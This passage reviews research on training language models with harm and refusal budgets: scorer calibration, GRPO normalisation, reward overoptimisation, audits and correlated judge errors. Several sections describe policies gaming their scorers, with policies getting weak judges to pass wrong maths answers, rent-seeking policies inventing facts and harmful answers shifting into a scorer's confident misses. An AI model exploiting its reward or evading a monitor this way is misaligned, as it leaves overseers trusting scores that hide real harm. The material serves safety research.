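When Han also put the corrected Jev scores in the base reward, harm on new prompts was 7.0%, compared with 5.7% when the base reward kept the raw scores. With a smooth Platt curve on the open readout, the corresponding figures were 8.7% and 7.6%. A smooth curve doesn't create ties, so ties can't fully explain the difference. The curve may have compressed the scores, which would have weakened the policy's updates. These are single runs, and the evidence for keeping the channels separate is weaker than the evidence for correcting the average.

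### Results on new prompts

The policy was Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that reads text and images. Han trained it on 120 harmful requests and 200 benign ones, with budgets of 0.10 for both harm and refusal. The harmful requests were difficult cases, on which four answers from the starting model included at least one harmful and one harmless answer. The test used 1,037 other adversarial prompts. These are averages over three runs with the open readout as the scorer:

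| Measure | No budget | Budget, raw scores | Budget, corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm, 1,037 new prompts | 8.9% | 7.6% | 4.8% |
| Harm, 441 prompts with the instruction in the image | 10.1% | 9.1% | 5.1% |
| Harm, HADES (a benchmark not used in training) | 28.9% | 23.6% | 12.8% |
| Refusals, 100 new benign requests | 1.3% | 2.7% | 4.0% |

Correcting the scores lowered harm in every run, by much more than adding the uncorrected budget had. It also roughly tripled refusals on the 100 benign requests chosen because they look risky, though the refusal rate stayed below the 10% budget. Han reports over-refusal of at most 2% on 400 benign queries, but 300 of those appear to come from a benchmark on which the policies almost never refused.

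A simple system prompt telling the untrained model to decline harmful requests did about as well on harm, at 5.0% on the new prompts and 12.4% on HADES, but with it the model refused 25% of the 100 benign requests. The two budgets achieved similar safety with far fewer refusals, which is the best argument for using them.

The HADES result of 12.8% is above the budget because the budget applies only to the training prompts. On easier prompts, the rate can be far below the budget. With Jev as the scorer, harm budgets of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 produced rates of 12.0%, 7.6% and 6.5% on the new prompts. Trainers can expect a lower budget to give a safer policy, but they still have to measure how safe it is.

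Jev's harm scores were too low by an average of 0.03 before correction and too high by 0.04 afterwards, so the correction did not make the average more accurate. Harm still fell from 7.5% to 5.8%, probably because the overestimate made the budget stricter. The open readout is better evidence for calibration, because its refusal bias shrank from 0.16 to 0.01.

All these harm rates come from a reference judge, Qwen3.8-Max, which also supplied the labels for the maps, so the correction could have passed the judge's mistakes on to the scorer. Han repeated the experiment with maps fitted on labels from Llama-3.3-70B. Harm was 6.6%, compared with 6.1% in the matching set-up with Qwen's labels, a difference that could be chance.

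One person also labelled 200 answers without seeing the judges' verdicts. The reference judge agreed well with this annotator (Cohen's kappa 0.85), but it flagged only 72% of the answers the annotator considered harmful. After adjusting for the sampling method, the annotator's harm rate was 11.2% and the judge's was 9.9%, so the reference judge also has a small mean bias. Applying the annotator's rates to single runs gave 13.6% harm with raw scores and 8.2% with corrected scores, which supports the main finding.

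A stricter judge with access to the images put the same two policies at 20.8% and 12.6%. The improvement is similar, but by this measure the corrected policy exceeds 10%.

It is unclear whether the results would hold for a large text model trained for thousands of steps. A longer run would give a biased multiplier more time to reach its cap, so calibration might matter more. The policy would also have more time to move away from the outputs used to fit the map.

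### Why GRPO cancels the multiplier

A correct average is useless if the multiplier doesn't affect the policy. With raw scores, the reward for output i on a harmful request is

rᵢ = 1 − (1 + λ)pᵢ

Subtracting the group's mean reward leaves −(1 + λ)(pᵢ − p̄), where p̄ is the group's mean harm score. The standard deviation of the rewards is (1 + λ)σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the harm scores. GRPO divides one by the other:

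Aᵢ = −(1 + λ)(pᵢ − p̄) / ((1 + λ)σ) = −(pᵢ − p̄) / σ

The multiplier λ cancels out. With corrected scores in the penalty, it no longer cancels exactly, but the division still keeps the advantages at the same overall size however large λ becomes. This explains why harm didn't fall in Han's runs with standard GRPO, even as λ rose.

The cancellation is complete only because the reward and the cost measure the same thing. When they measure different things, the division distorts the weights instead. Girgis and colleagues prove that a cost with weight λ and standard deviation σ_C has an effective weight of λσ_C/σ_S, where σ_S is the standard deviation of the combined reward. Suppose the reward has weight 0.8 and standard deviation 0.1, and an unrelated cost has weight 0.2 and standard deviation 0.5. The effective weights are about 0.62 and 0.78, so the cost counts for more than the reward.

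Their method, Constrained GRPO, standardises the reward and each cost separately and only then applies the weights:

Aᵢ = λ_R z(R)ᵢ − λ z(C)ᵢ

Here z is GRPO's usual standardisation within a group, and λ_R is the weight on the reward. If R = 1 − p, C = p and λ_R = 1, as for Han's harmful requests with raw scores, the advantage is −(1 + λ)z(p)ᵢ and the multiplier λ has its full effect.

In Girgis and colleagues' experiments, programs could check the costs exactly, so the results test the repair without bias from a learned scorer. In a small grid world, an agent had to reach a goal while stepping on lava or running low on battery at most 1% of the time. Standardising the combined reward made the agent avoid both almost completely, which was stricter than intended. Standardising its parts separately let the rates rise towards 1%, and the agent learned more reliably.

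The researchers also trained language models to solve school maths problems briefly, with constraints on correctness and format:

| Model size | Correct, combined reward standardised | Correct, standardised separately |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 64.0% | 71.2% |
| 3B | 75.1% | 80.2% |
| 7B | 73.1% | 88.7% |

The fix removes a weakness of GRPO but does not make it clearly better than the older method, PPO with a multiplier, which reached 89.1% at 7B. In a driving simulation, separate standardisation raised the share of scenes in which the car stayed in the drivable area from 88.7% to 92.8%, still below the 99% target.

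The simplest fix is to leave out the division, as the variant Dr. GRPO does. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that for right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation is exactly the size of the training update, so removing the division also changes how strongly the model learns from each prompt. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and Yin, 2026) proves that the division can speed up learning under certain conditions, although the difference disappeared in the paper's 7B experiments.

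Han's results fit this trade-off:

| Advantages | No budget | Budget, raw scores | Budget, corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not divided | 13.1% | 11.9% | 6.1% |
| Reward and cost standardised separately | 8.9% | 7.6% | 4.8% |

Leaving out the division made the policy more harmful at every stage. But it also moved the policy only about half as far from the reference model, measured by KL divergence, so trainers who want to preserve the model's other behaviour might still prefer it.

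### When a fixed weight is enough

Trainers who want a safer model but have no target rate don't need a scorer with the correct average. With Jev as the scorer, Han fixed the weight on harm at 2 and the weight on refusal at 0.5. Harm on new prompts was 8.1%, statistically indistinguishable from the 7.6% achieved with a budget.

A fixed weight can be the better choice when the scorer is biased. With the uncorrected open readout and undivided advantages, a fixed harm weight of 2 gave 9.7% harm, compared with 12.7% for the budget. The readout's refusal average was wrong, which produced a large penalty under the budget but did not affect the fixed weight. Correcting the scores reduced harm in the budgeted run to 7.1%.

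The right weight is hard to find. Han took the weight of 2 from the multiplier's peak in a run with a budget. A weight of 1.42, where the multiplier had settled, left harm at 12.0%, about the same as with no penalty. The sharp difference between the two weights may be partly luck, since three runs with the same Jev budget ended at 5.1%, 7.6% and 9.8%. Trainers would need several runs at each weight to choose one confidently.

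Developers who tune a fixed weight by trial and error would still need to label outputs after each trial to measure the rate of harm, so a fixed weight doesn't avoid labelling. For a small model, a few extra runs may be cheaper than building a calibrated budget. With a large model, or a scorer that changes often, it makes more sense to label a few hundred outputs first and correct the scorer's average.

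## Does the score still track harm once a model is trained against it?

Correcting a scorer's average on a few hundred labelled outputs helps only while the policy keeps producing similar outputs. Training changes those outputs because it favours answers with a high reward and a low measured cost. Some of these answers are safe, but others are harmful and the scorer underestimates their cost.

Take a harmful request with three possible answers and some invented scores:

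| Answer | Reward | Proxy cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful answer that the scorer catches | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful answer that the scorer misses | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |

The third answer is harmful, but the scorer rates it as safe with high confidence. With a budget of 0.10, the best policy under the constraint gives this answer every time. The policy's average reward is 0.9 and its proxy cost is zero, but its true cost is 1.

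A larger multiplier λ doesn't help, because after the penalty the missed answer earns 0.9 at any λ, while the caught answer earns 0.8 − λ and the refusal earns 0.1. The scorer's mean bias at this policy is −1, so Han's condition for a multiplier of zero, h ≤ d − b, becomes h ≤ 1.10, which every policy meets.

### Does the pressure stop at the budget?

A budget arguably makes this outcome less likely. When a learned score is the reward, a higher score always earns more reward, so training keeps pushing the policy to exploit flaws in the score. A budget only requires the measured cost to be low enough. Once it is, the multiplier falls towards zero, and the policy gains little from lowering the cost further.

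Suppose the policy in the example starts with a mixture of the three answers:

| Policy | Refusals | Caught | Missed | Reward | Proxy cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Caught answers become refusals | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Caught answers become misses | 60% | 10% | 30% | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Constrained optimum | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.90 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

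The second and third policies both exactly meet the budget, but only the second is safer than the starting policy. Training doesn't stop at either one. The constraint may no longer affect the policy, but the reward still moves it towards the missed answer.

The argument works better if answering harmful requests earns the policy no extra reward. If all three answers earned the same reward, nothing would push the policy beyond the budget, and the true cost would probably stay between 0.20 and 0.40. But Han's reward for harmful requests rises as the scorer's harm probability falls, so lowering the score still raises the reward after the policy meets the budget.

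Whether this happens in practice depends on whether the policy can find answers that the scorer misses, and how much they pay.

### Toxicity scores and human ratings

Early evidence came from attempts to make language models less toxic. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese et al., 2021) reports using classifiers to reduce toxicity in a 1.4B model and then asking people to rate the results. One method removed web pages from the training data if Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier, scored them above a threshold, the strictest of which kept 22% of the pages. Another method generated up to four continuations of a prompt and used a second classifier to choose one with a low score.

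The researchers measured how often at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5 on Perspective API:

| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 44% |
| Strictest filter on training data | 41% | 17% |
| Filter on outputs | 31% | 5% |
| Both filters | 8% | 1% |

At least three people then rated the toxicity of each of 300 continuations per method. Their average ratings fell along with the classifier's scores, so the reduction in toxicity was real.

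The high scores that remained were much less reliable. After the strongest interventions, people judged most continuations that scored above 0.75 to be harmless, and many of these mentioned a minority group. With the strictest training filter, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". The filter also made the model worse at predicting text, especially text about or by marginalised groups. A trainer who kept lowering a budget on such a score would mostly teach the policy to avoid harmless subjects.

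This study is better evidence about false alarms than about toxic text that gets a low score. The researchers deliberately gave annotators more high-scoring continuations, which left fewer chances to find such text. The pressure on the classifier was also mild, because neither filter used reinforcement learning and the output filter chose from only four continuations.

### How the real reward rises and falls

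Overoptimisation occurs when training keeps raising a learned score after real quality has begun to fall. Measuring it with human raters would require a huge number of ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6B "gold" reward model instead. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the pairs, then optimised a 1.2B policy against each proxy.

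They did this with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy. The average gold reward followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gain and β describes how quickly it wears off. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n gives:

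| d | KL divergence | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.00 |

The peak corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers. The researchers settled on the best-of-n formula after testing up to 1,000 answers, and the formula then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The answer that a small proxy scored highest out of 10 was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. The highest out of 100 was a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The highest out of 30,000 was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, above the sponge's. The gold model's scores are therefore questionable too, and the curves show how the proxy's scores diverge from the gold model's rather than from human judgment.

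Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, the share of any extra proxy score that is real is

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

When the two variances are equal, half of the gain is real, so the gold reward still rises, but more slowly than the proxy. The gold reward falls only if the proxy becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from the outputs it was trained on. Gao and colleagues consider this the main cause of the decline.

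Larger proxies remained more reliable under training, as did proxies trained on more comparisons, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 learned almost nothing. Like early stopping, a KL penalty kept the policy closer to its starting point but did not improve the gold reward at a given distance. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. A policy that stays close can still exploit a flaw near its starting point, as Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*.

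How far can trainers safely go with a given amount of data? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that the real gain can't exceed

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the limit on KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of real rewards, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the data term is 8.7, so moving much further than a KL divergence of 8.7 can't raise the ceiling. Ten times as much data increases the term only to 11.0 and the ceiling by about 12%.

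The proof assumes that rewards are independent and normally distributed, and nobody can measure p precisely, so the formula doesn't give an exact stopping point. But the predicted shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with a 70B gold model and proxies of 0.6B to 4B. More comparisons help, but with steeply diminishing returns.

### Holding each score at its useful limit

If a learned score is useful only up to a point, trainers can use constraints to keep the model from pushing the score past that point. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, using GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on everyday dialogue. One reward measured how closely a reply matched the wording of a reference reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking or informing. As a stand-in for real quality,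 they averaged other automatic measures of wording and variety.

The researchers first trained the model on each reward alone. Each time, the quality score rose and then fell, and they call the reward value at which it peaked the "proxy point". Because the two rewards were correlated, the best value of each depended on the other. The researchers fitted a surface to all the runs and found that the best pair of values differed from the two separate proxy points. Using this pair as the targets gave better results.

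The most successful method kept the policy as close as possible to the starting model while requiring each reward to equal its target. Its multipliers can be negative, so training pushes a reward back down if it overshoots, whereas an ordinary budget's multiplier stops at zero. A version that only required each reward to reach its target came second, and one of its rewards kept rising past the point where it was useful. Both beat standard PPO. Setting the targets 10% too high or too low made the results worse.

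This is the best support for the idea that constraints can prevent overoptimisation, but the setting is small and no people judged the replies. The method also needs some measurements of real quality to find its targets. Finding them took ten training runs, although the researchers also developed a search that works within a single run. More importantly, the method limits every learned reward and mainly aims to keep the model close to its starting point, whereas a harm budget limits the cost but leaves the usefulness reward unlimited.

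Trainers could limit that reward as well. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, replaced the raw reward r with the calibrated reward that CGPO uses, σ(r − r₀), which levels off as r grows. After one pass of PPO through the data, a 2B Gemma model trained on the raw reward had a length-adjusted win rate of 0.1% against its starting model, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. Training on the calibrated reward instead raised the win rate to 70.8%. The benefit was smaller with GRPO.

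A cap doesn't remove a confident miss, however. If trainers capped all rewards in the three-answer example at 0.5, the missed answer would still earn 0.5 and the refusal 0.1.

### Judges that accept more and more wrong answers

Judge models can fail badly when a policy trains against them. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured this failure on school maths problems with known answers. The study used GRPO without a KL penalty to train Qwen2.5 policies with 0.5B and 1.5B parameters, across 12 pairings of policy and judge. Each judge received a problem and a solution, but not the correct answer. The reward was the probability the judge assigned to the solution being correct.

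If a wrong answer counts as the cost, the share of answers that the judge rejects is the proxy cost. These are the results for the 0.5B policy on new problems after 150 training steps:

| Judge | AUROC at start | Errors according to judge | Real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.76 | 38% → 0% | 67% → 98% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 32% → 0% | 67% → 91% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 43% → 9% | 67% → 75% |
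| OLMo-2 7B | 0.83 | 41% → 6% | 67% → 79% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.84 | 40% → 12% | 67% → 70% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 53% → 42% | 67% → 67% |

As scored by the 3B judge, the policy would have met a 10% error budget while actually getting three-quarters of the problems wrong. Wang set no budget, so this result comes from training that optimized against the judge's score throughout. A constraint would influence training less if the measured cost were already low, but here it started at 43%.

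Judges that started with a higher AUROC generally ended up accepting fewer additional wrong answers (correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). But starting AUROC doesn't fully predict the outcome, since the 7B OLMo judge started with almost the same AUROC as the 8B Llama judge and ended up much less accurate.

Wang's results suggest that a judge's safety depends more on its own accuracy than on how much more capable it is than the policy. Wang compared a 3B judge of a 0.5B policy with a 7B judge of a 1.5B policy. The first pair had the wider gap in ability, yet its policy needed only about 26 steps to get the judge to accept half of the wrong answers it had initially rejected, compared with 90 for the second pair. However, 12 pairings are too few to separate the two effects formally.

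Wang also trained both policies with the correct answers as the reward. The 1.5B policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points, while the 0.5B policy showed no clear gain. The judges therefore did not cause the smaller policy's failure to improve, but the weaker judges probably caused its sharp decline.

### Frequent audits

Trainers can check a scorer during training by occasionally replacing its score with a better one. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested such audits on policies and reward models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, using the average score of two reward models with 8 billion parameters each as the gold reward.

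They first measured the problem without audits. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, 41% to 66% of the rise in the proxy reward had no matching rise in the gold reward. The gold reward levelled off rather than collapsing, which they attribute to the penalty.

Two proxies, both about 80% accurate and unable to check facts, produced opposite failures. One favoured confident detail, and policies trained on it invented facts about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of tests. The other favoured signs of diligence, and policies trained on it left 67% or 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, depending on the starting model. A trainer couldn't have predicted from accuracy alone which failure would occur.

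Both proxies also failed to penalise answers that agreed with a user's mistake, but this behaviour did not increase during training because neither proxy gave it extra reward. Training teaches a policy to exploit a scorer's mistake when doing so increases the policy's reward. In constrained training, the usefulness reward can provide that increase even if the cost model merely fails to detect the harm.

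Training proxies on more comparisons reduced the problem. When the policy chose the best of 64 answers, the unsupported share of the proxy gain was 42% for proxies trained on 5,000 comparisons, 25% for 20,000 and 17% for 80,000.

In an audit, an output receives its gold reward g instead of its proxy reward, minus a fine if the proxy was much too generous:

g − F max(0, proxy − g − τ)

F sets the size of the fine, and τ is a tolerance. If an output has a proxy reward of 2.0 and a gold reward of 0.5, and τ is 1.0, an audit reduces its reward to −2.0 when F = 5 and to −24.5 when F = 50. If trainers audit 20% of outputs in the first case and 2% in the second, the expected fine is 0.5 in both.

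The researchers kept the product of F and the audit rate at 1 and had two judge models compare the final policy's answers with those of the starting model:

| Outputs audited | F | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.6% |
| 2%, at random | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5%, at random | 0 | 68.0% |
| 5%, at random | 20 | 70.8% |
| 20%, at random | 5 | 71.4% |

Frequent mild audits worked better than rare severe ones. Rare large fines produce a few extreme training signals that dominate the updates, which may explain part of the difference. More audits also put more of the gold reward into training, but auditing 5% of outputs without fines helped only a little.

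Auditing only suspicious outputs gave the highest win rate, 73.1%, but it checked 8.2% of outputs instead of the planned 5% and was no more efficient per audit. Slightly more outputs than expected also fell just below the threshold for an audit. This could be chance, but random audits have no threshold that a model could learn to stay below.

The 2% audits cut the unsupported share of the proxy gain from 41% to 20% but barely improved the win rate. Once the gold reward is used in training, it is no longer an independent measure, so trainers need another reference judge to check the result.

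For a harm budget, random audits could also reveal the scorer's misses before they become common. If 5% of outputs are harmful answers that the scorer passes, a careful check of 50 random outputs has a 92% chance of finding at least one.

### Mistakes that do little damage

Not every mistake by a scorer harms the policy. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse which outputs become more probable during training. In the simplest case, the score that determines an output's probability, its logit, changes at a rate equal to

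probability of the output × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose a missed harmful answer has a probability of 0.001 and a reward 0.5 above the average. Its logit rises at a rate of 0.0005. The logit of an ordinary answer with a probability of 0.5 and a reward 0.1 above the average rises at 0.05, a hundred times as fast. Training may concentrate the policy on ordinary answers before the harmful one becomes common.

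Shang and colleagues prove that mistakes on sufficiently rare outputs have almost no effect, but their definition of "sufficiently rare" gets stricter as training continues. To keep the trained policy within ε of the one that correct rewards would produce, the starting probability of all the misjudged outputs together must be at most

2ε / (Δ e^(10B²T))

where Δ is the largest error in the reward, B is a bound on the size of the model's internal features and T is the training time. With ε = 0.01 and Δ = B = 1, the limit is about one in a million at T = 1 and four in 100 billion at T = 2. More common misses could still turn out to be harmless, but the proof offers no assurance. An answer that is rare on the training prompts may also be common on a user's jailbreak.

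A second kind of harmless mistake is to underestimate how bad an output is but still score it below average. The policy will generally move away from that output anyway.

Some scoring errors even help training. A policy can get stuck on mediocre answers if it writes them far more often than excellent ones, and scoring the mediocre answers too low prevents this. Shang and colleagues trained a 1.7B model to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier, giving half the reward for following only one could leave the model stuck on the easy one, while rewarding it only for following both could teach it both.

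These proofs use simplified policies and a single prompt, so the researchers also trained four language models with 13 reward models each. They adjusted the usual accuracy measure to ignore mistakes that should do no damage. The adjusted measure usually predicted the real improvement better than plain accuracy did, but its correlation with that improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Trainers therefore can't reliably choose a scorer by its accuracy on a fixed test, even with this adjustment.

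A scoring error that doesn't harm the policy's updates can still distort the average cost that is compared with the budget. Suppose 20% of outputs are dangerous, with a true cost of 1, and the scorer gives them 0.7. If the average score is much lower, the policy still learns to avoid them, but the measured average cost is 0.06 too low.

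## Can a second judge catch what the first one misses?

Trainers who can't run a strong judge on every output can score most outputs with a weaker one and use the strong judge only for uncertain cases. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, identifies seeking further guidance when needed as a key property of an AI judge. A separate reference judge can then measure the result.

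A second judge helps more when its errors differ from the first judge's. Suppose a scorer that takes little compute and a stronger judge each miss 10% of harmful answers. If both judge every answer and their misses are independent, only 1% of harmful answers get past both. If they share half of their misses, 5% do. But if the stronger judge checks only the answers the scorer is unsure about, and the scorer is confident whenever it misses, the full 10% get through.

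### Confident misses before training

The most direct test for harm is *Jev-as-a-Reward*, which uses Jev's probability p that an answer is harmful. Jev's confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p, and answers with a confidence below 0.93 can go to a stronger judge. The researchers chose 0.93 because it was the lowest threshold at which at least 95% of the confident verdicts on 100 labelled answers were right. A harmful answer with p = 0.40 has a confidence of 0.60, so it can go to the stronger judge, but one with p = 0.03 has a confidence of 0.97, so it is accepted as safe without a second check.

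They first tested Jev on human-labelled answers from WildGuardTest, 267 of which were harmful. Jev was uncertain about 19.4% of all the answers, so they set the thresholds of two guard classifiers to leave the same share uncertain:

| Scorer | Harmful answers confidently passed | Harmless answers confidently flagged | Misses shared with Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 30 | 0 | – |
| Llama Guard 3 | 29 | 4 | 15 |
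| WildGuard | 33 | 1 | 16 |

If the errors were independent, Llama Guard 3 would have shared about three of Jev's misses (30 × 29/267). They shared more, so replacing one scorer with another, or requiring both to pass an answer, would help less than their separate error rates suggest. Some of the overlap may come from labeling errors, since if a person wrongly marked a harmless answer as harmful, it would count as a miss for all three scorers.

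A stricter threshold of 0.99 cut the share of harmful answers that Jev confidently passed from 11.2% to 1.9%. But 63% of all answers then needed a stronger judge, and that judge could still have missed the same harm.

### The share and the amount of missed harm

The researchers then used Jev's scores to train Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. On harmful prompts the reward was 1 − p, and on other prompts it penalised refusal. No run used a budget or a multiplier, so any conclusion about constrained training is an inference.

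Two reference judges, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b, measured the harm. The amount of missed harm is the percentage of answers to harmful prompts that a reference judge calls harmful and Jev confidently passes. The share is the percentage of harmful answers that Jev confidently passes. These are Qwen3Guard's figures for four Llama runs, comparing the first 50 training steps with the second half of training:

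| Reward | All harm | Amount missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, run 1 | 10.3% → 3.0% | 1.48% → 0.54% | 14.3% → 18.1% |
| Probability, run 2 | 13.9% → 4.0% | 1.74% → 1.30% | 12.5% → 32.1% |
| Yes/no, run 1 | 17.1% → 16.5% | 2.41% → 3.93% | 14.1% → 23.9% |
| Yes/no, run 2 | 19.5% → 12.4% | 2.00% → 3.74% | 10.3% → 30.2% |

In the first row, 10,000 answers would include about 1,030 harmful ones early in training, of which Jev confidently passes 148. Later in training, they would include 300 harmful ones, of which it passes 54. The number of harmful answers Jev passes fell by 64%, while the number of other harmful answers fell by 72%, so the ones it passes make up a larger share of a much smaller harmful total. Someone who looked only at that share would wrongly conclude that the policy was learning to exploit Jev.

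The amount of confident misses matters more for a budget. Each one adds almost nothing to the measured cost, so together they lower the scorer's average by roughly their share of all outputs. In the first row that share is about 0.005 by the end, which is small compared with a budget of 0.10. In the third row it is about 0.04, so a policy that appeared to meet the budget could have a real harm rate of 0.14, unless false alarms offset the misses.

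Eleven runs used Jev's probability as the reward, and four of them also rewarded helpfulness on harmless prompts. The amount of missed harm fell in all 11 runs by Qwen3Guard's labels and in 10 by gpt-oss's labels. Seven of the decreases by Qwen3Guard's labels were statistically significant. However, the share of missed harm rose in most runs.

This is encouraging, but these runs did not reward the policy for helping with harmful requests. A budgeted run that also rewards usefulness on those prompts could do worse, because an undetected harmful answer could then earn more reward than a refusal.

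### A yes/no reward and a different scorer

In the yes/no runs, an answer earned 1 if Jev's harm probability was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Missed harm rose significantly in both runs by Qwen3Guard's labels, and gpt-oss's labels also showed increases. The researchers call this escape, because the policy moves harm to where the scorer's confident judgments are wrong. A benchmark alone would have hidden the increase, since the success rate of harmful requests on HarmBench fell from 28.7% for the starting model to about 16.5%.

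The probability reward may have avoided this because it distinguishes between answers that Jev classifies as safe. Suppose Jev misses a harmful answer, giving it a 0.05 probability of being harmful, and gives three refusals a probability of 0. The rewards are 0.95, 1, 1 and 1, and after GRPO divides by their standard deviation, the harmful answer gets an advantage of about −1.7. With a yes/no reward, all four answers get 1, so the group provides no training signal. In the Llama runs, this happened with 92% of the groups of answers to harmful prompts under the yes/no reward, compared with 70% to 75% under the probability reward.

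This explains why a yes/no reward fails to remove some misses, but not why they became more common. In a later breakdown, the increase was significant only on medical and mental-health prompts, and the gpt-oss results did not confirm that pattern. The researchers also tried the yes/no form of Jev's score only on Llama. Trainers have good reason to prefer the probability to a yes/no reward, but the cause of the increase in misses is still uncertain.

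When WildGuard replaced Jev and the reward was still a probability, the reference judges disagreed on whether missed harm increased. By Qwen3Guard's labels, it stayed between 0.1% and 0.3% in both runs. By gpt-oss's labels, it rose from 0.95% to 2.01% in one run, a significant increase, and from 1.18% to 1.54% in the other. Most of the answers behind the rise began with a refusal and then gave the requested content. Qwen3Guard labeled only 18 of 310 such answers unsafe.

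StrongREJECT, a separate test with its own grader, also rated both WildGuard-trained policies as more harmful than the starting model. That makes it more likely that gpt-oss was right, although nobody checked these answers by hand. If Qwen3Guard had been the only reference judge, the runs would have looked successful.

### What people made of the misses

Two annotators labelled 200 outputs from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs that used Jev's probability and a stronger KL penalty. Leaving out two outputs that Jev confidently flagged, the results were:

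| Verdicts of the models | Outputs labelled | Harmful by the final human label |
|---|---|---|
| Jev confident it is safe, Qwen3Guard flags it | 60 | 8 (13.3%) |
| Both call it safe | 98 | 2 |
| Jev uncertain | 40 | 9 (22.5%) |

People therefore judged most of the supposed misses harmless. Qwen3Guard's flags in the top row include its "controversial" label, but even among the 18 outputs it labelled unsafe, only two were harmful by the final label. On these figures, the reference judge overstated missed harm by a factor of seven to nine. It also missed some harm, as the two outputs in the middle row show.

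With only 60 outputs, the 95% interval for the 13.3% rate runs from 5% to 23%. The annotators' disagreement adds uncertainty. Their Cohen's kappa was only 0.21, and one designated annotator's label settled the disagreements. The rate would be 33.3% if a harmful label from either annotator were enough, and zero if both had to agree.

Stronger judges were also tested on the ten confident misses in the top two rows. GPT-4o mini, the second judge in the training experiments, caught none of them. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both caught the same one and missed the other nine.

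One catch in ten is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. This is evidence against a frontier model catching most of these misses, but it can't distinguish a nearly useless judge from one that catches a third of them. A larger sample would narrow that range but wouldn't settle whose verdicts are right. The annotators never both called a miss harmful, so the stronger judges may have been correct to pass some of them. Every audited output came from the end of training, so the audit can't show whether missed harm grew during training. It also didn't cover the yes/no or WildGuard runs.

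The stronger judges did much better on the outputs Jev was uncertain about. GPT-4o mini caught seven of the nine harmful ones and GPT-5.6 Sol caught eight. But GPT-4o mini also flagged 58% of the harmless ones, compared with 26% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Those false alarms probably affected training. When GPT-4o mini decided the uncertain cases, the two Llama policies refused 50% and 39% of the harmless but risky-looking requests in OR-Bench-Hard, compared with 26% and 16% with Jev alone. Harm on HarmBench was somewhat lower with GPT-4o mini, but the difference could be due to chance. The choice of a second judge should therefore depend on how often it raises false alarms as well as how well it catches harm, because false alarms can use up an over-refusal budget.

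### Why judges make the same mistakes

Judges share errors on other tasks too. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, took Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of seven rating tasks, which covered essays, dialogue and other writing. Three language models judged the same 84 items, and 242 of their 252 verdicts (96%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. The estimated rate for independent errors was 50%, based on how often each model gave that same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and human label. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated the errors almost as often.

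These tasks measured quality rather than harm, and ambiguity may explain part of the overlap. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on items that several people had rated, 62 were on items where the raters had disagreed. But the overlap probably doesn't come only from decision models being quick and shallow, since the other judges reasoned before answering.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that accurate models share more of their errors, as do models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. The two most accurate judges may therefore not be the best pair for catching each other's errors. Comparing their verdicts can also miss shared errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that when models share an internally consistent error, there is no contradiction to detect.

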